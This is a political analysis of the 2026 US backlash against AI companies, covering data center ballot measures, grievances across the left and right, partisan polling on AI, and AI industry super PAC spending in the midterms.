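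These defeats will not all hurt the industry equally. Nine of the 40 measures were advisory, and three in Maine imposed pauses of only six months. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters supported a measure that requires developers of very large data centers to give the village financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. Edgewater, Florida, went further and wrote a ban into its city charter.

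Republican areas rejected data centers just as firmly. Clinton County, Ohio, gave Trump roughly three-quarters of its vote in 2024. In Wilmington, the county seat, about 80% of voters turned down all four proposals to rezone land. Even if the city is less Republican than the county, Democrats alone could not have produced that result. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Piqua, Urbana and Upper Sandusky among the Ohio towns that approved bans. All three are in strongly Republican counties. Piqua's voters also recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a $1 billion project by Meta, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

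These places are not a representative sample of the country. Towns usually vote on data centers after a project has caused a dispute, and about half of the measures were in Ohio. The title of Rogelberg (2026), *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, indicates that the movement there was well established before election day.

Local measures also carry no party label. A Republican could reject a data center and still vote for every Republican candidate, much as Ohio Republicans punished Governor Herrick in 1905 without leaving their party. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that worries about data centers probably did not flip many votes. Some Republican politicians still thought it wise to act. In September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, but he lost in November to a Democrat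 who had blamed him for the speed of construction.

Opponents complained mostly about electricity, water, noise and land. Mahoney also mentions pollution, and points out that Black environmental organisers had been fighting it for years before Bannon or the Future of Life Institute took an interest. Opponents also objected to subsidies. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said that rural Texans had noticed politicians closing schools for lack of money while "giving billions to data centers".

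Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). If payments do not win people over, their objections may go beyond practical complaints about bills.

### Six grievances

Across the four episodes, critics made at least six separate complaints about AI companies.

| Grievance | Who raises it | What they ask for |
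|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Unions, Sanders, conservatives who speak for workers | Public consent to major changes in work; a wide share of the gains |
| Electricity bills, water and noise | People who live near data centers, in both parties | Bans, pauses, local votes; developers who pay for their own power |
| Harm to children | Parents, teachers, Paxton, Blackburn, many Democrats | Tests before release; legal liability |
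| Concentrated wealth and power | Sanders, Elizabeth Warren, Bannon, Hawley | Limits on monopoly; no bailouts; less corporate money in elections |
| Human dignity | Mainly religious conservatives | No legal personhood for AI; chatbots that identify themselves as machines |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | AI safety groups, some researchers, Sanders | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe; independent oversight |

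The complaint that chatbots harm children most resembles the one that worked against Meta, since it involves identifiable victims and a product that a court can examine. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had taken his own life, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The next month his father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his son. Weigel observes that protecting children from chatbots felt to Democrats like going after "Big Tobacco" in the 1990s. Republicans such as Paxton reached the same position through their experience as parents and teachers.

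The left and right criticize concentrated power in almost the same terms. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Hawley's warning about "a concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent" next to Warren's complaint that big technology companies have too much power over the economy and democracy.

Concern for human dignity, at least in religious terms, comes mostly from the right. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that the main issue for evangelicals is "man's place in the cosmos". In their view, God created people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". The actors' union also signed the declaration, but was probably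 more worried about its members' livelihoods than about religion.

These complaints contradict one another less than the ones about online speech did. An AI company can protect children better without offending people worried about jobs. But it can also address the complaints one at a time. A developer that pays for its own power plant and keeps children off its chatbot might satisfy many neighbours and parents while continuing to build more powerful models.

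Some critics also reject their allies' reasons. Roger McNamee, a technology investor turned critic of Silicon Valley, argued in 2025 that companies talk about the danger of human extinction because it makes their products seem revolutionary and helps them raise money. Aguirre's institute considers the danger real and the best reason to stop the companies. Both want to restrain the same firms, but McNamee would see a law against superintelligence as a response to the companies' marketing.

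### How far they agree on a remedy

The allies agree most easily on opposing special treatment for AI companies. They opposed a ten-year exemption from state AI laws, and the declaration's signatories oppose bailouts and any exemption from oversight. The allies also agree on some rules that protect children and make companies liable for harm.

Bannon and Sanders are closer on frontier models than their argument about China suggests. Bannon signed the declaration, which calls for a conditional prohibition of superintelligence. At the September conference, Sanders announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, which he planned to introduce with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed federal testing of the most advanced models. So the agreement extends to policy as well as blame.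 But a ban on one country's companies raises the question of what to do about another's, and Bannon and Sanders have opposite answers.

Other members have never wanted to slow AI down. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers told the White House that they did not want to see the AI revolution "slowing", only "accelerating responsibly". The 17 governors wanted American dominance in AI. Both groups helped oppose the ban on state laws, but neither is an obvious supporter of a pause.

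The deepest disagreement may be about what would count as a solution. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) uses the name AI Populists for people on the left who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Breaking up the companies or putting them under public control could be enough for them. AI safety groups would fear a dangerous model whoever owned it, and a breakup might even leave more companies racing one another. Allen would presumably still consider AI a blasphemous imitation of God if it were publicly owned.

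Gage also shows that some of the groups do not treat the companies as enemies. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on frontier developers. A populist who wants to make AI money unacceptable in politics would have to refuse funding that some safety advocates accept.

### From data centers to frontier models

Brookings calls data centers a "proxy" for broader anxiety about AI, because they are the most visible part of it. People can also vote on a data center, which they cannot do with an AI model. After the November elections, Casar went further, calling the revolt the "early tremor" of a much bigger political earthquake. Payments have failed to win people over and opposition has spread quickly, which both fit this interpretation. In the first three months of 2026, opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects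 as in all of 2025.

The measures themselves give less support to it. They regulate land, electricity, water and money, and some would apply to any large development. Bonatesta reports that voters in Grove City, Ohio, must now approve any project that covers more than 50 acres or exceeds set limits on power and water, which could include a factory. Someone who supports that rule may have no opinion about superintelligence. An NBC News exit poll found that 56% of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show which one voters had in mind.

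Gage identifies data centers as the issue that unites left-wing and right-wing populists against the industry. It is easier to unite around than rules for frontier models because the harms are local, a town can act without waiting for Congress, and nobody has to decide first what to do about China. A law on frontier models would require members of both parties to agree on which models are dangerous, who should test them and what happens to a company that fails.

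Local opposition could still affect frontier AI companies, even if no one intends it to. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the capacity planned in the United States. One of the Texas sites, meant mostly to serve Anthropic, would use 6,400 megawatts. Delays on that scale would probably slow the development of new models. But a company that loses one site can look for another and train the same model there. None of the measures that voters approved in November requires anyone to test that model.

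## How opinion of AI companies divides by party

Polls on AI tend to mix four things: worry about the technology, support for rules, views of the companies, and trust in each party to handle the issue. A person can fear AI and still think well of OpenAI, or want strict rules and trust neither party to write them. A Republican who votes against a data center may not have turned against the company that would use it. In autumn 2026, Democrats and Republicans were close on many rules but further apart on how fast AI was developing, and they had begun to disagree about some of the companies.

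### Worry about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. In 2021 and 2023, the Pew Research Center found them about 15 points more likely to say that AI's growing presence in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By 2025 the gap had closed. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* cites Pew figures for that year showing that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

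A year later, the parties differed clearly on a related question, whether AI was developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Overall, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%).

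The two results are not directly comparable, because someone can worry about AI without objecting to its pace. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who said she had "all the normal concerns" but that the speed "doesn't really bother me". She might have counted as worried in Pew's survey but not in AP-NORC's.

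Other evidence suggests that Democrats have become the more worried party. Axios and the Harris Poll survey Americans each year about the reputations of 100 highly visible companies. In the May 2026 edition, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages (40% to 32%).

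Some of this may be generational. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and younger voters lean left. But pessimism about work does not change steadily with age. In the Harris survey, Generation Z was the most pessimistic group at 42%, but baby boomers (37%) were more pessimistic than millennials (33%).

### Support for rules

The parties agreed more about what the government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said so in each case. But Democrats cared more about environmental harm, while Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China. Similarly, Bannon and Sanders agree on banning superintelligence but disagree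 about China.

A large majority of likely voters also supports regulating AI in general, and that majority is very unlikely to consist only of Democrats. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% said in September that the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, and 26% preferred to leave it to the market.

The most detailed questions about holding companies responsible come from the Institute for Family Studies, which has a stake in the answers because it has campaigned against preemption. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports the institute's survey of almost 6,200 Americans, many of them in five Republican states and Michigan. About 80% of the national sample wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 62% wanted states to be free to regulate how businesses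 and households use AI. Both measures had strong support among people who leaned toward Trump and those who leaned toward Kamala Harris.

Support for major penalties also depended on the harm. Around 70% of respondents favoured them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide or gave instructions to a terrorist, but only 43% did when the AI gave a student incorrect study help. Respondents seemed to be judging responsibility more than expressing a general wish to punish the industry.

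Toscano and Stone then ran an experiment in which they told each respondent about a candidate in their district, randomly choosing the candidate's party (Democratic or Republican) and one of three positions. Both Trump and Harris voters became more favourable to candidates who supported liability for harm to children. On preemption, however, Republicans nationally were fairly neutral, and the strongest objections came from Republicans in states such as Louisiana and Michigan. Toscano and Stone advise caution about how people say they would vote, but the difference between the two issues is still informative because preemption had brought the left-right coalition together.

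Support for rules can also depend on who would enforce them. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats may have been thinking of the Trump administration when they answered about the United States. If so, some of these opinions could reverse when the presidency changes hands, even if views of AI stay the same.

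Opposition to data centers depends less on party. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that Republicans opposed a data center in their own community by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's movement opposed one by 42% to 25%. Some respondents cited distrust of AI and its industry, but others cited land, natural resources or utility bills.

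### Views of the companies

The clearest sign of a partisan divide over a frontier AI company is the gap in OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris survey. The score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. Gaps also widened for Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and for Meta, TikTok and X. The change in OpenAI's gap could mean that Republicans' opinion of the company improved, that Democrats' opinion worsened, or both.

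Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies, while OpenAI ranked 68th. Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute might have lowered Republicans' opinion of Anthropic or raised Democrats', but perhaps few people had followed it. Republicans may also have been warming to AI companies in general, which could have offset any damage.

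Republicans' opinion of AI can also change quickly. Navigator Research, a pollster aligned with the Democrats, tracks AI's net favourability, the percentage of people with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. Navigator's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that this figure rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October among Republicans, and from −9 to +1 among Americans overall.

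The swing is smaller over a longer period, because Republicans' net view had been +17 in December 2025. The unusual month was September, when leaders of AI companies were publicly asking for a slowdown. Navigator notes that the recovery came a few weeks after Trump's AI summit, where he said the companies should regulate themselves. The summit may have reassured Republicans, but 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the executive order he signed. Chance could also explain part of the change. If each survey had included 400 Republicans, for example, the margin of error on the change in their net view would have been about 13 points.

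A favourable view of AI is still not a favourable view of the people who sell it. Navigator found that more Americans disliked than liked each of the four technology executives it asked about, but two of the four were largely unknown:

| Executive | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 36% | 56% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 27% | 53% |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 13% | 22% |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 6% | 12% |

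Two-thirds of Americans said they did not know enough about Altman to have a view, and 83% said the same of Amodei. A campaign to make either of them a villain would therefore have to introduce him to the public first, as campaigners against Purdue did with the Sacklers. Republicans had much firmer opinions of Musk and Zuckerberg, who are better known. Musk's net favourability among Republicans was +31 and Zuckerberg's was −12, so they did not view all rich technology executives the same way.

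### Which party people trust

In the weeks before the midterms, pollsters disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 2 points on AI, the only issue in the poll on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports said Democrats had a "significant advantage".

| Poll, 2026 | People surveyed | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | No preference |
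|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, published September 15 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Rasmussen Reports, September 16–20 | Likely voters | "Significant advantage" | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Adults | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, about 17% both equally |
| Navigator Research, October 1–5 | Americans | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure |

Different answer choices probably explain much of the disagreement. AP-NORC and Navigator let people say they trusted neither party, and around four in ten took that option or, in Navigator's case, said they were unsure. In the Times/Siena poll, 82% chose a party. Many of them may have had only slight preferences, which can easily produce a 2-point lead in either direction.

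Navigator also asked about "Trump and Republicans" together, so Republican voters who like the party better than Trump on AI could not say so. This probably hurt the party's result, because only 33% of Navigator's respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI. AP-NORC's figure was 31%.

Timing may also have mattered. The Times/Siena poll came out just as Trump was dismissing warnings about AI, so its respondents had less time to react than those in later polls. But AP-NORC found almost a tie two weeks later, so it is unlikely that voters had moved sharply toward the Democrats. Partisan bias among the pollsters doesn't explain the pattern well either, since Rasmussen, whose results have often been more favorable to Republicans than other pollsters', agreed with Navigator about who was ahead.

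The gap between the parties varies widely by age and gender. Rothschild reports that Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. They also led by 14 points among men and trailed by 6 among women.

Neither party had made AI its own issue by then. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle AI better, while roughly three in ten in each group trusted neither party. In Navigator's poll, 44% chose neither party or were unsure on AI, compared with 20% on immigration.

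Party loyalty returns when a question names two politicians. Another survey asked whether Harris would have done a better job than Trump on various issues. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* reports a 65-point gap between the parties on AI regulation. That was the smallest gap of any issue in the survey, but only 10 points below the gap on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

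### What political messages change

The largest experiment on political messages about AI took place just before the 2024 presidential election, when neither party in the United States said much about the subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three statements by a fictional politician, or none:

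- **Optimistic:** automation and AI will raise productivity and create jobs, so the government should promote them.
- **Pessimistic:** they will cost jobs, lower wages and make work worse, so the government should protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the effects are uncertain, so the government should promote the technology and protect workers too.

None of the statements named a company. The pessimistic and balanced ones included a warning that the benefits could end up with "tech tycoons", but they attributed the harm to the advance of technology and did not describe anyone as deliberately causing or hiding it. The experiment therefore tested only part of a villain frame.

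Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Mentioning tycoons had no obvious effect on the remedies people chose. Battiston and colleagues grouped breaking up large technology companies with stricter rules on AI and social media. Among respondents who said they had paid attention, support for these measures rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic statement and by 2.4 points after the optimistic one, which did not mention tycoons. It rose by 4.8 points after the balanced statement. Perhaps just reading about the subject made people more willing to pick a policy from the list.

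The study's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces the potential for mobilization. The researchers measured mobilization by asking whether people would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements. Willingness to sign fell by about 3 points after the optimistic statement and 3.5 after the balanced one. It did not change significantly after the pessimistic statement, which is the closest of the three to an anti-industry campaign message.

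The researchers also report that the statements reduced polarization, by which they mean how evenly people split between the optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not the gap between parties. Their index is four times the product of the shares choosing each petition, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when half choose each and is 0 when everyone chooses the same one. Compared with the group that read nothing, the index was 0.095 lower after the balanced statement, 0.037 lower after the optimistic one, and 0.013 higher after the pessimistic one. The effects on petitions and policy did not differ significantly by political ideology, which gives some reason to doubt that a gloomy message about AI automatically divides left from right.

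The effects on policy preferences had disappeared about two months later, when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again. One statement by an invented politician is also a weak substitute for a campaign in which real leaders take sides. Most of the participants were German or Italian, though the results were similar in all three countries.

Toscano and Stone tested a message with a stronger accusation. They showed people quotations about AI without naming the speakers, including Josh Hawley's claim that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite". Forty-four per cent agreed with it, compared with 35% for David Sacks's call to cut red tape and help American companies win. But Pope Leo XIV's appeal to the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", which accused nobody, was the most popular, at 60%. Many people apparently found an elite a convincing villain, but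 they did not need one to want AI companies to behave responsibly.

### Beliefs about winners and losers

Opinions of AI companies may differ because people disagree about how AI will affect workers and consumers. In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, the political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whether AI would help workers or replace them, and how it would affect wages, prices and product quality. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group people by patterns in their answers.

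*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups that the method produced. "Complementers" see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable, and "substituters" expect it to replace them. "Skeptics" doubt its promised effects, while "uncertains" do not know what to expect. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) explains that complementers tend to prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Substituters are more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration.

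That combination spans left and right, since American politicians on the left are more likely to propose taxes on automation and those on the right are more likely to propose restrictions on immigration. Some substituters may therefore be the kind of voter a left-right campaign hopes to recruit. But Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines", and they expect that politicians could easily exploit the division.

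Their evidence cannot show whether expecting AI to destroy jobs leads people toward a party or whether people adopt the expectations they hear from their own side. The data also date from November 2023, a year when Pew found Republicans more worried than Democrats. That balance has since changed, so the link between party and beliefs about AI may have changed too. Magistro and two colleagues have a grant to track these beliefs over the next two years, which should make it clearer whether the beliefs or the party support comes first.

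### Four triggers of partisan division

Voters take cues from politicians, so it matters how legislators become divided. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied state legislatures when AI was new to them. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also traced four AI laws through committee hearings and votes.

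They identify four things that can trigger partisan division: how legislators define the problem, which policy tools they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue is attached to. The state laws provide examples of each.

| Possible trigger | Parties mostly agreed | Parties divided |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Secret software in bail decisions (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination by insurers (Colorado, 2021) |
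| Policy tool | Telling job applicants about AI and asking for consent (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
| Participants | Mostly academic witnesses (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Area of policy | Schools and policing together (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) |

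Supporters of an Idaho bill first argued that software for deciding which defendants to release before trial could be racially biased. When other legislators objected, the Republican sponsor emphasised that nobody could see how the software reached its results. He agreed to drop a requirement to show that the software was unbiased, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, had helped to draft the bill. This suggests that companies that could lose business to AI can give Republicans a reason to support regulation.

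In Colorado, a bill on insurers' use of AI passed on a party-line vote in 2021, after ten insurance associations and a dozen advocacy groups had taken opposite sides. A year later, a stricter bill on facial recognition split Republicans. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The two laws differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which trigger of partisan division mattered most.

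The survey of legislators suggests that their general agreement may not last once they discuss details. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of early agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Most legislators in both parties wanted to start regulating AI without waiting, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans also thought it much more important to listen to private companies. Only about 43 Democratic offices took part, so the exact percentages are not reliable. The laws support the general point, since Illinois Republicans had accepted notice and consent before some of them rejected reporting requirements.

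AP-NORC's results fit the idea that people divide by party over AI when the issue is already partisan. Neither party had an established position on keeping AI under human control, and supporters of both gave it similar importance. They differed on environmental harm, which was already a Democratic issue. An activist may therefore get a more partisan response by attacking an AI company over its carbon emissions than over its chatbots.

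Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they left out any bill that partisan conflict blocked. Their cases also come from a time when AI developers had little experience of lobbying state legislatures. Clearview AI, one of the two industry opponents in the Colorado debate on facial recognition, had been founded only five years earlier. Developers' lobbying has since become more coordinated and sophisticated.

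## AI money and party competition in the 2026 midterms

Besides lobbying legislatures, AI developers and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections. The two largest spending networks each backed candidates from both parties, apparently to keep allies in both. But the Trump administration had become the industry's most powerful defender, and Democratic candidates were attacking Republicans over that support. AI companies could therefore end up aligned with Republicans because they moved toward that party, Democrats moved against them, or both.

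### The president as protector

AI executives drew close to Trump as soon as he returned to office. The day after his inauguration in January 2025, Sam Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna later gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. According to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), technology companies became the majority funders of Trump's $300 million White House ballroom, and his administration later dropped investigations into them. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and the order of events does not prove that the gifts influenced his administration.

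After the Senate refused to stop states from regulating AI, Trump tried to do part of this himself with an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. It also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety. The exception responded to the complaint Republicans and Democrats share most widely, while the order still offered developers much of what they wanted.

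Anthropic did not have this protection. It had clashed with the administration over its safeguards and was funding a campaign for stricter rules. The move toward Trump came mainly from OpenAI's leaders, technology investors and the large platforms.

Trump's public position on AI shifted during the autumn of 2026. In mid-September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported, and at his AI summit that month he said the companies should regulate themselves. On October 4 he announced a government AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 6, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), he offered to work with states that "want to become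 RICH" by embracing AI. Two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

These statements were confusing as elite cues, because a Republican voter could have found support in them for either side. By September the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown, so the president was protecting the industry from limits that part of it wanted.

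### Two networks that backed both parties

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans gave at least as much between them. GZERO Media also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, among the network's backers.

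The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A Republican strategist and a Democratic strategist run it, and it supports Democrats through one super PAC, Think Big, and Republicans through another, American Mission. It copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards friendly politicians in both parties and punishes hostile ones. Weigel noted in 2025 that Fairshake had faced little popular anger because only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, whereas anger at AI was growing faster than many in either party had expected.

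Published figures for how much Leading the Future raised vary widely. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the total at more than $75 million in June, while GZERO Media puts it at $125 million and Common Dreams, a progressive site, at $140 million. Gage found that pro-industry super PACs had reported spending $27.9 million on federal candidates by November 6, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. The higher totals therefore probably include pledges or money spent outside federal races. For example, the network also paid for a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

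Public First, its main rival, wants binding rules for frontier AI companies. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. It too has an arm for each party. Gage describes its strategy as making sure both parties "own the issue".

Public First is only partly Anthropic's network, though people often call it that. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network's super PACs, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave the network $1 million, and some of the company's researchers gave to the super PACs. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, funded one allied group, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded another.

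By Gage's count, super PACs that support AI regulation spent $44.4 million on federal candidates, well above what pro-industry groups spent. Tobacco and oil companies never faced opponents with that much money. Much of the pro-regulation money came from people who work in AI, so a voter who wanted to punish the industry could not easily do it by opposing the candidate backed by AI money.

### The fight over Alex Bores

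Most of the two networks' money went into primaries, where candidates from the same party compete. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, of which $21.3 million concerned one Democrat, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress in Manhattan, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts Public First's support for him at about $15 million, while Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs on his side. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two companies behind the networks that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you" on children, jobs or the environment.

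Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, though perhaps not because of the spending. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was not a neutral observer, but the network did not celebrate the result either. Josh Vlasto, its Democratic co-leader, said it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", which is milder language than its early attacks on regulation.

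Primaries are in one respect a better test of AI money than the general election, because the candidates share a party and a national swing can't decide the result. The networks' primary records look excellent. At the time of a CNBC report after the New York vote, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had no result yet. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores.

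But a group can build such a winning record by backing favourites. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that Fairshake does this by spreading fairly small sums among candidates who would win anyway. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Republicans could also defy the AI industry and win during primary season. Axios reported that Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state Senate in June after months of public defiance over AI safety. He did not need to present his position as agreement with Democrats.

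### Making AI money toxic

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together took a more hostile approach. Guardrails Alliance draws support from employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. The group had raised $5 million, according to a New York Times report cited in AInauten's *New Super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, Aims to Rally Tech Workers*. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with the strategist Karthik Ganapathy.

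Gage describes their strategy as making AI money "toxic" and making Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. The two aims have different effects on a left-right coalition. A Republican could also refuse AI donations, and some conservative critics of the companies would applaud, but the second aim depends on Republicans being on the other side.

The teachers' federation had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside Steve Bannon in March. It could agree with Bannon about chatbots and want Democrats to win Congress without contradicting itself. But its members' dues were now helping to pay for both a cross-party campaign and a group whose success would tie the issue more closely to the Democratic Party.

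### The results by party

The Democrats Public First supported won in November, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. The table lists the most prominent general-election candidates each network supported, according to Gage, but omits Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |
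| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Party predicted the results much better than support from either side of the AI debate did. In Florida's 25th district, for example, the Democrat, Moskowitz, won with the backing of the pro-industry network, while the pro-safety network backed his Republican opponent, Singer.

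Accounts differ on how many competitive races Leading the Future entered. Gage says it entered three and lost them all, but also lists Moskowitz's victory separately from its wins in safe seats, which would make its record one win in four. Accounts also differ on its spending in South Carolina. Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on Graham, who lost, while federal filings in Gage's guide show only $3.2 million for her. Stan also cites a WIRED report that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. If the larger figure for Graham is right, she and Flint together received more than half of that total, so WIRED may have counted South Carolina as safe, as Republicans certainly had.

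The Alliance for a Better Future, a separate pro-AI group that supports Republicans, backed three more losing Senate candidates. It spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 on Ashley Hinson in Iowa. Whichever races one counts, the pro-industry side did badly in the competitive ones. Sledge found before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

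Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the best record, since all ten politicians they opposed lost. Their combined target count is 11 because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, the California Democrat who had read out Purdue's emails at the 2020 hearing, so the groups were willing to oppose at least one member of the party they wanted to help.

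### A Democratic wave

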